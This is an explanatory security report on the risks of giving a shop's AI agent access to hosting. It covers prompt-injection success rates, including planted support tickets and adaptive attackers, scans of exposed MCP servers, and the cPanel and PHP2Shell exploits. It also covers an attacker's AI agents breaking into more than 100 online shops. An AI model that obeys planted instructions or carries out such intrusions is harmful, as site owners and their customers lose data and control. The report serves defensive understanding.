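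Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks submitted to its competitions. A single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. In the scenarios where the agent uses tools, which are closest to a shop's connector, no attack succeeded within 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

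By contrast, *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of planted instructions, found that the agent was compromised in 19.6% of attacked runs on average, as judged by a language model. A stricter check with fixed rules gave 15.4% for the same experiment. The 0.1% and 19.6% figures differ mostly because the benchmarks used different models, attacks and definitions of success, so neither is a reliable estimate of the risk to a particular site.

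### One hundred planted records

Even a low success rate can add up, because submitting a support ticket costs almost nothing. Suppose each planted ticket has a 1% chance of hijacking the shop's agent, and the outcome of each ticket is independent of the others. A single ticket then fails with probability 0.99. The probability that 100 tickets all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

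The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − 0.37, or about 63%. The attacker would need 69 tickets for a 50% chance and about 300 for a 95% chance.

Real attack attempts are not independent, mainly because targets differ in ways that an average success rate hides. Researchers might send one ticket to each of 100 shops and hijack one shop's agent, a success rate of 1%. If every agent has the same 1% chance of being hijacked by each ticket, at least one of 100 tickets to the same shop will succeed 63% of the time. But if one agent is always hijacked and the other 99 never are, sending 100 tickets to a randomly chosen shop will succeed only 1% of the time.

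Measurements on Claude models fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model after 1 and 100 attempts. For newer models, Anthropic published a test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The fourth column below is calculated in the same way as the 63%.

| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Observed |
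|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% (7 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 200 | Over 99% | 68% (27 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78% (31 of 40) |

In every row, repetition helped the attacker less than it would have if the attempts were independent, since all 200 attempts failed in some scenarios while attempts succeeded repeatedly in others. Repetition still helped a great deal. Sonnet 5 followed only three planted instructions in a thousand, but the attacker eventually succeeded in nearly a fifth of the scenarios.

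Resending the same text is less effective than sending a new one, because a model that ignored the text once is likely to ignore it again. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model that followed the most effective type of attack about half the time. With ten independent attempts, at least one would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, but resending one prompt ten times succeeded about 94% of the time. In a real shop, attempts can also affect one another in other ways. If the agent reads twenty tickets in one session, one suspicious ticket could make the model less likely to follow the rest, and an owner who sees many strange tickets may switch the agent off.

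### Attackers who revise their text

Repeated attacks can also succeed more often than the calculation suggests if the attacker learns from each failure. Wang and colleagues fixed their 350 attacks in advance, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well a persistent attacker would do. Experiments on other kinds of agent suggest that adapting after each failure makes attacks much more successful.

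*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents that operate a web browser on 1,024 tasks. The original planted instructions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. An automated attacker then revised each failed instruction, with up to 64 attempts per task. Success rose to 31% against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

Similarly, Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate of any model on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, 0.1% per attempt, but 9.26% of the automated attacker's attempts succeeded against it in the coding test. Gray Swan had trained that attacker on the same scenarios using earlier Claude models. The two tests involve different tasks, so the attacker's training may not account for the whole difference. Owners comparing models should still give more weight to tests in which the attacker could adapt.

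In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers could more easily make an agent give a false or manipulated answer than make it change something in the application. Against Sonnet 5, the revised attacks succeeded on 41% of the tasks that only required a particular answer and on 8% of those that required a change. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more vulnerable, at 97% and 84%. Creating an Administrator account in the shop would be a change, so the lower figure for each model is more relevant to an attacker who wants control.

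Both experiments let the attacker practise on the target, which Anthropic says real attackers typically can't do. Repeated attempts on a live site also risk discovery. But an attacker could easily copy a shop built from WordPress, a free plugin and a publicly available model by installing the same software, then refine the ticket on the copy and submit only the version that works to the real shop.

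## Internet scans for open agent connections

Researchers contact connectors running on the internet to learn how owners set them up in practice. A scan can count the connectors that reply to a stranger and list what they offer, but it usually can't show who owns a connector, what it is for or whether the data behind it is real.

### How researchers find a connector

An MCP server is easy to recognise because every session starts the same way. The client sends a request called `initialize`, and the server replies with the protocol version it uses and the kinds of function it has. The client can then request the list of tools without running any of them.

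Anyone looking for open agent connections can find addresses to try through Shodan, FOFA and Censys, search engines that regularly contact machines across the internet and store the replies. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan for text typical of MCP and got 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent `initialize` to each, and 7,973 replied as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

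The independent researcher Nicolás Padilla combined eleven sources for *Exposed by Design*. They included the three search engines, code-sharing sites, software registries, directories of MCP servers and the public logs of website security certificates, which Padilla searched for names containing "mcp".

These methods are more likely to find connectors that are advertised or at an obvious address. The shop's connector would be neither, because a WordPress plugin puts it at a longer path on the shop's ordinary domain. Zhou and colleagues also counted each combination of IP address and port only once. Many sites on shared hosting use the same combination, so at most one of them could be counted.

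Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* lists only 14 services for publishing platforms such as WordPress in April 2026. WordPress's MCP Adapter alone had more than 60,000 active installations by November, so such scans probably reach very few WordPress connectors. Many of these connectors would reject anonymous requests anyway, since the adapter requires some kind of login.

### What researchers may do to a stranger's server

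Censys took the most cautious approach, recording tools' names and descriptions without running any of them. Zhou and colleagues went a little further by testing sign-in systems, but they used their own accounts and stopped before any step that would have exposed a real user's data.

Padilla ran tools on servers whose owners had not agreed to a test. Padilla checked for SQL injection by sending a search that would return extra rows if the flaw existed, then compared the size of the replies and kept none of the contents. Padilla also timed replies to find out whether a server could be made to contact internal addresses. One server took 11.9 seconds to respond to such a request, compared with 0.3 seconds normally. Padilla tested command tools only with harmless commands that repeat a word. Padilla left out tests that could overload a server, opened at most three connections at a time to any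 one hosting platform, and gave developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

Padilla justifies this with the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for internet research, and points out that every tested server was open to the public. But a stranger can't be sure what a tool does before calling it. A tool with a dull name might send an email or charge a card, and an owner who forgot to add a login has not agreed to experiments. Censys doesn't call the tools it finds, so it can't tell a working tool for running commands from one that does nothing or requires a token when called.

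### What the live tests found

Padilla ran four scans in July 2026 and confirmed 640 different servers, 414 of which went through the full set of tests. Padilla found 68 flaws worth reporting to developers. The automated tests flagged 38 servers for command or SQL injection, 29 for letting an outsider make the server send requests, and 18 for revealing tokens.

The figure of 68 is more reliable because Padilla checked those by hand. Padilla has not measured how often the automated tests raise false alarms and asks readers to treat the totals for each kind of flaw as estimates. Padilla worked alone, so nobody else reviewed the manual checks, but anyone can repeat them because the testing software is open source.

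The confirmed flaws resemble those that auditors find in source code. One document search tool passed the search text straight into a database command. Another document tool would fetch any web address, including an internal one where cloud servers keep their credentials. Both developers have since fixed the flaws, the second by restricting the tool to approved sites.

Padilla also counted 687 tools for running system commands that required no login. An attacker who found a working one could run commands on the machine without needing a bug, a password or an AI model. The number is doubtful because Padilla derived it from tool names and descriptions, and because Censys had found exactly 687 "system control" services in April, using a different method on a different set of servers. Padilla does not explain the match. Censys also found about 90 servers offering a tool with a name such as `run_command`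 or `shell_exec`, a smaller figure that is easier to interpret.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer replied three days later. Padilla attributes this to developers' laptops, previews of unfinished projects and test runs, which suggests that many of the servers were never business websites. Of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated critical, only 9 (22%) had stopped replying. Critical servers therefore seem to stay up longer than the rest, though one three-day interval is weak evidence of a general pattern.

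### A server without OAuth may still have a lock

*Exposed by Design* reports that 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) lacked an OAuth sign-in. Those 380 were not necessarily open to everyone, because many servers require a bearer token or an API key instead. In the run of 21 July, Padilla found that anyone could call the tools on 106 of 464 servers (23%).

Padilla's sampling method also pushes the 91.8% up. A server that strictly follows the OAuth rules refuses a stranger's first request and tells the client where to sign in. Padilla confirmed a server only if it accepted that request, so the sample would have missed most servers with a strict login.

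Zhou and colleagues did include servers that demanded a login, and sorted all 7,973 by how they let clients in.

| How clients get in | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No login at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About 70% of these servers lacked OAuth, but only about 41% had no login. The share an attacker could use could be lower than 41%, because Zhou and colleagues did not try the tools on all of those servers.

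Zhou and colleagues looked inside a random selection of the servers. Most held test or demonstration data, but one belonged to a company's customer-records system, and anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 entries with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The company had meant the server for its own staff and had forgotten to require a login. Zhou and colleagues reported the exposure. They don't say how many servers they opened to find it, so the case doesn't show how common such exposures are.

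### Why the counts differ

The totals from different scans range from hundreds to tens of thousands. The scans counted different things.

| Scan | Servers found | What counts as one server | Open to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (published May 2026) | 7,973 | An IP address and port, with or without a login | 3,233 had no login |
| Censys, 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | A service, even if many share one address | 11,379 listed at least one tool |
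| Censys, 6 May 2026 | Over 21,000 | The same | Not stated |
| *Exposed by Design*, July 2026 | 640 | A web address that accepted the first request | 106 of 464 in one run |

Censys's total rose by two thirds in eight days mainly because its scan had started only on 24 April and was still finding servers. The 12,520 services it found were on 8,758 IP addresses, one of which hosted 177 of them. Counted by address, Censys's total is fairly close to that of Zhou and colleagues, but this is partly coincidence, since Censys counted only servers that replied without a login.

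Padilla's count of 640 is far lower because the scan was far smaller. Padilla took at most 500 results from each Censys search and dropped every address that did not reply correctly. The three totals therefore do not show that the number of connectors fell sharply over the summer.

Older scans found fewer servers. Goldberg, of the security company Knostic, reported 1,862, and all 119 that the company checked by hand showed their tools to anyone. The security-rating company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 with no authorisation in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). The numbers have clearly grown, but the scans used methods too different to calculate a rate of growth.

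Censys sorted the services it found by tool name to see what they were for. Databases were the largest type, with 1,056 services, and many offered a way to run any SQL. Another 356 were for online shops, mostly built on Shopify or WooCommerce. An open connector to a shop could give a stranger the same order records the owner wanted the agent to read.

Censys can't say how many of these were real shops. About 43% of all the services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other, which suggests they were copies of the same software, and some may be unused templates. One server, named "prod-corp-mcp-server", displayed what looked like a large company's API keys, but Censys concluded that the keys were fake and that the server was probably a decoy.

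### Faults in the login itself

Zhou and colleagues examined 119 servers with OAuth in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common was in dynamic client registration, the feature behind the MountDev flaw. When a user approves an application, the sign-in service sends a one-time code to an address the application gave at registration, and the application exchanges the code for a token. On 114 of the 119 servers, a stranger could register an application with any address.

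An attacker can therefore register a fake application, send the shop's owner a genuine link to the sign-in page, and receive the code when the owner clicks "approve". The attacker can then use the connector as the owner. The page could warn the owner by showing where the code will go, but on 72 of the servers it did not. Servers should send codes only to addresses on an approved list and show the address before the user agrees.

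One of the affected servers manages database projects, including running queries and changing table structure. It put the address users return to after signing in in a part of the link that an attacker could alter, and did not check it afterwards. An owner who clicked an altered link and signed in would have handed the account to the attacker. Storing the address on the server would have prevented this.

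Zhou and colleagues chose the 119 from the 2,428 servers with OAuth, keeping only those that supported automatic registration and that they could test from start to finish. The 119 are therefore not a random sample, and they leave out many companies' servers with strict access rules. The attacks also need a victim to click a link, which isn't necessary for attacking the 3,233 servers with no login.

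### Agent dashboards

Many agents have a web page where the owner gives them tasks, stores credentials and reads their history. If that page is reachable from the internet without a password, a stranger can give the agent instructions directly, without planting them in a ticket.

Censys (2026) counted more than 294,000 IP addresses exposing one of 43 AI tools, up about 60% from about 183,000 nine months earlier, in October 2025. The count includes programs for running models as well as for building agents, and a reachable tool may still require a login. cPanel's login page is also normally reachable from the internet, which doesn't mean that anyone can get into the server.

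A login page doesn't stop attackers who can exploit a flaw without logging in. Langflow, a program for building agents in a browser, had 169% more exposed installations than nine months earlier. Since 2024, 18 of its security flaws have received CVE numbers, and several of them let a stranger run code without logging in. Exposed installations of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to different AI companies' models, nearly doubled. LiteLLM stores the owner's API key for each company, and attackers have already exploited a flaw in it that doesn't require logging in.

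Counts for a single program vary as much as counts of MCP servers. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and control through a web dashboard. In February 2026, SecurityScorecard, a security-rating company, reported 135,000 exposed installations, while a scan on 31 March confirmed 63,070. Thousands of the machines in the March scan were also running a database service. The scan could not show whether those databases held live data, which would determine how much an intruder could gain from the dashboard.

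### Databases behind sites that AI tools built

An agent can also expose a database without a connector, by building a site that gives the public too much access. Lovable, for example, builds websites from plain-language descriptions and usually stores their data in Supabase. If nobody sets up row-level security, anyone can use the public key in a site's pages to access all of its data.

Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's rival Replit, noticed the problem on 20 March 2025 in a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. Its database exposed the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer (2025) explains in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that the pages Lovable generated often enforced limits that the database did not, so an attacker could bypass the page and query the database directly.

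The next day Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, scanned 1,645 sites that Lovable featured as examples. According to *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025), 170 of them, about 10%, let anyone read information about their users, including names, email addresses, financial details and secret API keys. Palmer had an interest in finding fault with a competitor, but anyone with a browser can easily check the finding.

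INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 and warns that outsiders could write to the databases as well as read them. Lovable disputes the entry, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application. Even if customers should have written the rules, just as many databases were open. That responsibility is also hard to meet for customers who chose Lovable because they can't write software.

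A much larger scan followed in November 2026. The German security firm Crissy Field took 159,041 Lovable projects from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that 34,545 of them used Supabase. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* gives the results:

- 24,664 projects, or 71% of those using Supabase, returned some records to a visitor who had not logged in.
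- 7,403 sites, or 21%, returned email addresses.
- One company's database returned more than 1,000 passport records.

The 71% overstates the harm because some tables, such as a shop's catalogue, are supposed to be public. The 21% is a better guide to leaks, since few sites intend to publish their customers' email addresses. The 21% can't be compared directly with Palmer's 10%, which was a share of all the sites scanned, whether or not they had a database. On that basis, Crissy Field's share would be under 5%. But Palmer looked at sites that Lovable had chosen to showcase, and counted other kinds of data besides email addresses, so the lower figure isn't evidence that Lovable's sites have improved.

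Lovable replied that the scan reflects a wider problem with how people set up Supabase. Other evidence partly supports this. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026) reports that the security company RedAccess found more than 5,000 exposed sites made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Deng, Fan and Meng's *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports an audit of 200 live applications written almost entirely by AI, 91% of which had at least one flaw.

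Some security vendors' scans need to be read with more caution. Symbiotic Security tested 1,072 AI-built sites and reported that 172 let anyone delete records but only 39 had fully readable tables. It would be odd for so many owners to hide their data yet let strangers erase it. The gap more likely arises because a Supabase database can accept a deletion request, delete nothing when row-level security hides every row, and still report success. A scanner that relied on that reply would count the site as vulnerable.

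### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, became popular in January 2026. Its founder said AI had written all the code. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how Wiz researchers found the site's Supabase key in its JavaScript within minutes and queried the database for a list of agents. The database returned the agents' secret tokens. With row-level security in place, it would have returned an empty list or an error.

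The database exposed 1.5 million tokens, 35,000 email addresses and about 4,000 private conversations between agents. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. Some of the conversations contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI API keys, so the leak could also harm people through accounts that had nothing to do with Moltbook.

Wiz contacted Moltbook's operator on the evening of 31 January, and the repair took four attempts over a little more than three hours. The first fix closed the tables of agents and owners but left others open. Later that night, Wiz found that a stranger could still edit any post, and changed a live one to prove it. An attacker with the same access could have carried out a stored prompt injection without using a form or ticket, by putting instructions into posts that thousands of agents would read. Changing the live post was the most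 intrusive part of the research. Wiz could not undo the change after Moltbook blocked editing, so the operator had to delete the post.

The operator could have prevented all of this with a few database rules. The repair was slow because the rules apply to each table separately, and the operator was discovering the tables one by one. An owner in the same position should first list every table, then decide who may read and who may change each one.

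### Openings that scans miss, and people who use them

Internet scans can't see connectors that run on the owner's own computer, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. They also can't see servers on private networks, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their scan missed servers behind firewalls or services such as Cloudflare. A malicious support ticket can still reach an agent that uses any of these, so the number of open connectors is a poor measure of how many agents an attacker could influence.

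A scan also cannot show whether anyone has used an opening. Wiz and the researcher Jameson O'Reilly independently found Moltbook's database. If two honest parties found it within days, a criminal could have too, but confirming that would require the site's own logs.

Server logs show that unknown parties are searching for open agent connections. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examines two weeks of logs from a small server that hosted a WordPress site and a few others. Requests from 49 addresses began a correct MCP conversation, although the server had no connector. Some may have come from research projects, because Censys's scanner would leave similar traces. Visitors also requested the configuration files in which AI applications such as Cursor and Claude keep server addresses and sometimes passwords, which is harder to explain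 as research. A careless upload can leave these files in a site's public folder.

The scanners sent their MCP requests to `/mcp`, a path WordPress plugins do not normally use, so they would have missed the shop's connector. The configuration file is the more immediate danger. An owner should keep such files out of the folder the web server publishes and replace any credential in a file that has been there, even briefly.

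## Which parts of a hosting environment intruders use

Probes of this kind show what strangers are looking for, but not where they get in. Investigators learn that from hacked servers, decoys and sometimes the criminals' own computers, which the criminals often leave open. Most of the break-ins they recorded in 2026 did not involve an agent belonging to the site's owner. The records still help an owner decide what to connect to an agent, because the agent would use the same control panel, scripts and database that criminals already attack.

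The hosting control panel accounts for the most compromised machines in 2026, because of one flaw in cPanel. Server-side scripts come second, although more separate campaigns got in through them. The recorded attacks on agent connectors are mainly attempts.

### The cPanel flaw

In the spring of 2026, a flaw in cPanel, CVE-2026-41940, let anyone on the internet log in to a server without a password. Its severity is 9.8 out of 10. The flaw also affected WHM (Web Host Manager), which hosting companies use to manage every customer account on a server. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026), it gave intruders control of the server itself, its databases and all the websites on it.

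When somebody tries to log in, cPanel creates a session file, which records who the visitor is and which checks they have passed. cPanel wrote this file too early, before the login had succeeded, and did not clean the text the visitor had sent. An attacker could use that text to add entries to the file, including one that identified them as root, the account with unlimited rights over the server. Two-factor authentication gave no protection, because the file also recorded whether the visitor had passed it.

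WebPros, which develops cPanel, published an advisory on 28 April and released the fix a few hours later. Help Net Security's *cPanel zero-day exploited for months before patch release (CVE-2026-41940)* reports that Daniel Pearson, who runs the hosting company KnownHost, traced attempts to exploit the flaw back to 23 February, so attackers had known about it for at least 64 days before the advisory. A source told the trade publication webhosting.today (2026) that somebody had reported the flaw to cPanel about two weeks before the advisory, and that cPanel first replied that nothing was wrong. cPanel did not answer the publication's questions about this.

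The early attacks may have been small. On KnownHost's network, Pearson saw intruders check that the method worked and then leave. The mass attacks began after 29 April, when the security company watchTowr published a technical analysis and a working demonstration. A customer reported on a cPanel forum that, on the evening of 29 April, an intruder took over a newly rented server that did not yet host any websites.

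Several organisations counted the exposed servers and the damage.

| Count | What it counts | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.5 million | cPanel servers reachable from the internet, from a rough search | Rapid7 |
| 1,052,657 | Machines running cPanel or WHM | Censys |
| About 650,000 | Internet addresses with an exposed cPanel or WHM | Shadowserver |
| 44,000 | cPanel addresses likely compromised and attacking decoys, 30 April | Shadowserver |
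| 15,448 | cPanel machines behaving maliciously, 1 May | Censys, with GreyNoise |
| 7,135 | cPanel machines displaying files that ransomware had renamed | Censys |
| 194 of 1,692 | Japanese cPanel servers hit by the same ransomware | Macnica |

The first three rows are estimates of the same number. The number of websites is far larger because one server can host hundreds of customers. WebPros puts the number of domains on its panels at 60 million.

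Intruders appear to have controlled about 7% of the exposed addresses at the peak. The two figures behind that estimate, 44,000 and 650,000, are comparable because both come from Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that monitors attacks across the internet. Shadowserver counted a server only if it attacked one of its decoys, so it would have missed a server whose intruder only copied data. It may also have counted some servers wrongly. The count of attacking servers fell to 3,540 by 3 May and to about 2,000 a day later. Hosting companies were installing the fix at that time, but a server that has stopped attacking others may still have an intruder in it.

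Censys' *The cPanel Situation Is…* (2026) reports that GreyNoise, a company that labels machines by their behaviour, marked 146 cPanel machines as malicious on 30 April and 15,448 the next day. cPanel machines made up about 80% of that day's increase in malicious machines of all kinds. Their share of all malicious machines was under 15%, not the 80% that some reports gave.

The ransomware figures look inconsistent. More than one server in ten was hit according to the Japanese count, but less than one in a hundred worldwide according to Censys's. Censys could see renamed files only on servers that listed their folders publicly, so its count of 7,135 is a minimum.

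### What the intruders installed

At least four groups exploited the cPanel flaw CVE-2026-41940, for different purposes. The group behind the "Sorry" ransomware encrypted files and left a note asking for contact. It also deleted backups, according to Help Net Security's *Multiple threat actors actively exploit cPanel vulnerability (CVE-2026-41940)* (2026). A shop whose only backup was on the same server would have lost both copies. Censys found an encrypted `wp-config.php` on 795 machines, so many victims were WordPress sites. Other attackers replaced the sites' pages and demanded 0.1 bitcoin.

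A second group installed a version of Mirai, malware that makes a machine join attacks on other machines. The Indian hosting company HostMyCode reported that these intruders also created new administrator accounts, switched off security logs, changed firewall rules, ran cryptocurrency miners and collected passwords from the server's other accounts. A third group used the flaw to spy on government and military organisations in South-East Asia.

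The fourth group may matter most to an owner who thinks the danger has passed. Help Net Security's *Stealthy hackers exploit cPanel flaw in active backdoor campaign (CVE-2026-41940)* (2026) describes research by the security company XLab into intruders who added a hidden login key and a PHP web shell, then altered cPanel's login page to send them every username and password typed into it. They also copied database passwords. A customer's password captured at login could still work after the host installed the fix.

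For that reason, the advice to hosting companies is to rebuild an affected server from a backup made before the break-in. Intruders hid their ways back in several places, including login keys, daily scheduled jobs and a program that gives root rights to any user. Leftover API tokens can also let them back in. webhosting.today recommends replacing every root and reseller password, API token and SSH key even when a check finds nothing. If the shop's agent connects to cPanel with a token, the owner has to replace that token too, and should look for any others that nobody remembers creating.

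### Flaws that start from a customer's account

Attackers could exploit the April flaw without an account, but in August and September cPanel fixed others that required one. cPanel's *Security* (2026) describes one that let a customer with permission to add certain domains create any file on the server. The Hacker News' *New cPanel Flaw Lets a Hosting Account Run Code as Root* (2026) reports fixes for three more, including one that let any logged-in account run code as root and another that let an account change other customers' databases.

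These flaws could let an intruder do more with a hosting token. On a server without the fixes, somebody who got into one customer's account could leave the home directory to which cPanel confines its official agent connection. The intruder would still have to find a way from the token or the agent to the faulty function, but a token that allows everything the account can do makes that easier. The shop's owner cannot install the fixes, because on shared hosting only the hosting company can.

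### Hacked WordPress sites and online shops

Criminals often hack websites to use them in attacks on other people. In August 2026 the security company Check Point described an operation it called StopAndProtect, which used nearly 2,000 hacked WordPress sites. Kumari explains in *How hackers turned nearly 2,000 WordPress sites into malware infrastructure* that the sites stored malware, passed commands to infected computers and received the stolen data. Some displayed a fake CAPTCHA that tricked visitors into running a command on their own computers.

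Hacked sites suit this purpose because they have an established name and real visitors, and because nobody can shut down 2,000 of them at once. Their owners may not notice, since the pages can keep working as before.

Check Point found that many of the sites ran outdated versions of WordPress or its plugins. One had not been updated since 2021 and had nearly 40 known flaws, including SQL injection, login bypasses and unauthorized uploads. Outdated software is a likely way in, but many outdated sites have not been hacked. Proving that intruders got in this way would require each site's logs or a comparison with sites that were not hacked.

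The number of victims is also approximate, because Check Point warned that some of the more than 6,000 internet addresses it had found in the operation's logs by 26 July belonged to other researchers' test machines. Much of the evidence came from the attackers' carelessness. They left folders of stolen data open on the hacked sites and apparently infected one of their own computers, from which Check Point recovered a tool for managing the sites. The tool let the attackers upload and delete files on many sites and switch the fake test on or off.

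Other campaigns in the records are of similar size:

- In November, the FBI linked more than 1,000 hacked WordPress sites to Gootloader, malware aimed at people who search for legal information, according to Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *FBI Links 1,000+ Hacked WordPress Sites to Ransomware*.
- A group called WP-SHELLSTORM used automated tools and known flaws to plant backdoors in thousands of WordPress sites. eSecurity Planet's *WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed* explains that investigators learned this from the group's own server, which stood open for 22 days.
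- Vandals put files on more than 7,500 sites that run Magento, a program for online shops. Analysts believe they used upload functions that required no login, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Launch Mass Attacks on Over 7,500 Magento Websites Worldwide*. The attackers appeared to be showing off, but anyone who can upload a greeting may also be able to upload a web shell.

From 4 September, attackers used a flaw called StyleSmuggler to run code on the servers of online shops that use Magento or its paid version, Adobe Commerce. They needed no account, and no fix existed yet. Sansec, a company that protects online shops and discovered the attacks, found that a successful attack left a small program on the server, waiting for commands. One version of the program also added a scheduled job that restarted it twice an hour. At that stage, Sansec had not seen anyone use the backdoor for anything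 further. Adobe has since published a hotfix.

Some hacked WordPress sites have no flaw in their scripts. Shadowserver lists several ways the criminals behind SocGholish, a long-running operation that spreads malware through legitimate sites, may have got in, including guessed passwords, leaked or reused passwords, passwords stolen by malware on someone's computer, and flaws in the hosting platform, plugins or themes. It does not know which of these was most common. Investigators who look only for outdated plugins will miss intrusions that used a valid Administrator password, because these leave no trace of a flaw.

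This uncertainty matters for agents because an agent's credential is one more password that malware on the owner's laptop can steal. However the intruders got into the hacked sites, they ended up with their own scripts or files on the server.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, researchers found two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, in PHP itself, which about 70% of websites use. If a request used up PHP's memory at the wrong moment, PHP could stop with data half-finished and then treat it as complete while cleaning up. An attacker who arranged the memory carefully could get PHP to run their code without an account, regardless of which program the site used.

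The PHP project released fixes on 21 October for versions 8.2 to 8.5. It releases none for older versions, so their users depend on whoever supplies their copy of PHP. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that 73% of PHP installations on the internet were running unsupported versions at the time. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that a week after the release, Censys counted 32.5 million services that still reported a vulnerable version and 11.2 million that reported a fixed one. Some of the 32.5 million were probably safe, because Linux distributions often fix a program without changing its version number. Another 60 million services did not reveal their version.

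On 17 October, four days before the PHP2Shell flaws became public, Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt to exploit them. Cloudflare saw hundreds of thousands of attempts within hours of the announcement and millions by 22 October, according to Root.cz's Czech report *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. According to its title, nobody had yet confirmed a successful attack.

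The first confirmed success was against decoys run by the researcher Adel Karimi. Then the security company Dream recovered the logs and tools of attackers who had broken into Palo Alto Networks firewalls. A firewall's management page can run on PHP, although few people think of it as a website. The attackers found 19,000 firewalls on the internet, identified 240 as vulnerable and got into 24. They also entered a management server belonging to an organisation linked to the US government. Dream estimated that about 10% of attempts worked, according to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*.

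These conditions favoured the attackers because firewalls of the same model run identical software, so an attacker can work out the memory layout in advance. Websites differ in their PHP version, its extensions and the application running on it, so an attack built for one rarely works on another.

Attackers made mass attempts to exploit the flaws after the announcement, but by early November these had not led to mass break-ins. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* found that all the vendor-confirmed successes were on firewall management pages. Wiz had seen no complete break-in among the systems it monitors. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, said that attackers had used the flaws to enter a European government's network, but later withdrew the claim.

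Differences between websites will protect them less if cheaper AI models catch up with the most advanced ones. In tests by Hacktron, a security company, the most advanced models adapted an attack to a new target within hours, while the open models it tried could not. On the shop's server, a successful attack would let an intruder run code with PHP's permissions.

### One criminal's agents and 1,200 shops

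In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched one attacker's AI agents target online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks and, by their own records, got into more than 100.

Snorre Fagerland could watch because the attacker had left its own control panels open. *Inside Cairn*, Fagerland's 2026 report for NorForge, describes a search on Shodan and Censys for the web pages of Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. The search found more than 20 unprotected pages that were probably in criminal use, and 14 of them belonged to this attacker's group. Satter's Reuters report, *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, gives the same account. National Law Review's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Target Company Websites* (2026) instead says that the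 operators of the hacked websites had left their panels open on the internet. The mix-up may have come from a detail in the Reuters report. After failing to get into one big company's main application, the agents found a control panel belonging to the company, and after hours of trial and error they reported a way to run commands through it.

In Cairn, each target is a project with a starting point and a goal. The agents post what they discover on a shared board, decide what to try next, and continue until they reach the goal or have nothing left to try. The person in charge can add hints. In fewer than 100 Chinese characters, this attacker asked for a way to run code on the server without logging in and suggested methods that included SQL injection and file uploads. One project, against a large American retailer, ended with a web shell on the site.

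A successful break-in took about 23 hours. The agents seem to have combined Anthropic's Claude Code with a cheap DeepSeek model, and Fagerland estimated the total cost at $5,000, or about $50 for each success. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian report, gives an average cost of about $5 per project, including those that failed. The attacker chose shops with between 200,000 and 1.5 million in traffic, much larger than the small shop with the ticket form, but at $5 an attempt a criminal could afford to try smaller ones.

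The figure of 100 is less certain than the open panels because it depends on what the agents recorded as successes, and agents can be wrong about that. Reuters identified and contacted some of the companies. Deere, which makes farm machinery, said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja said the attack had reached a separate site with product support pages. Cummins was investigating a report about a supplier's site, and two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins. The other companies did not reply, and Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took.

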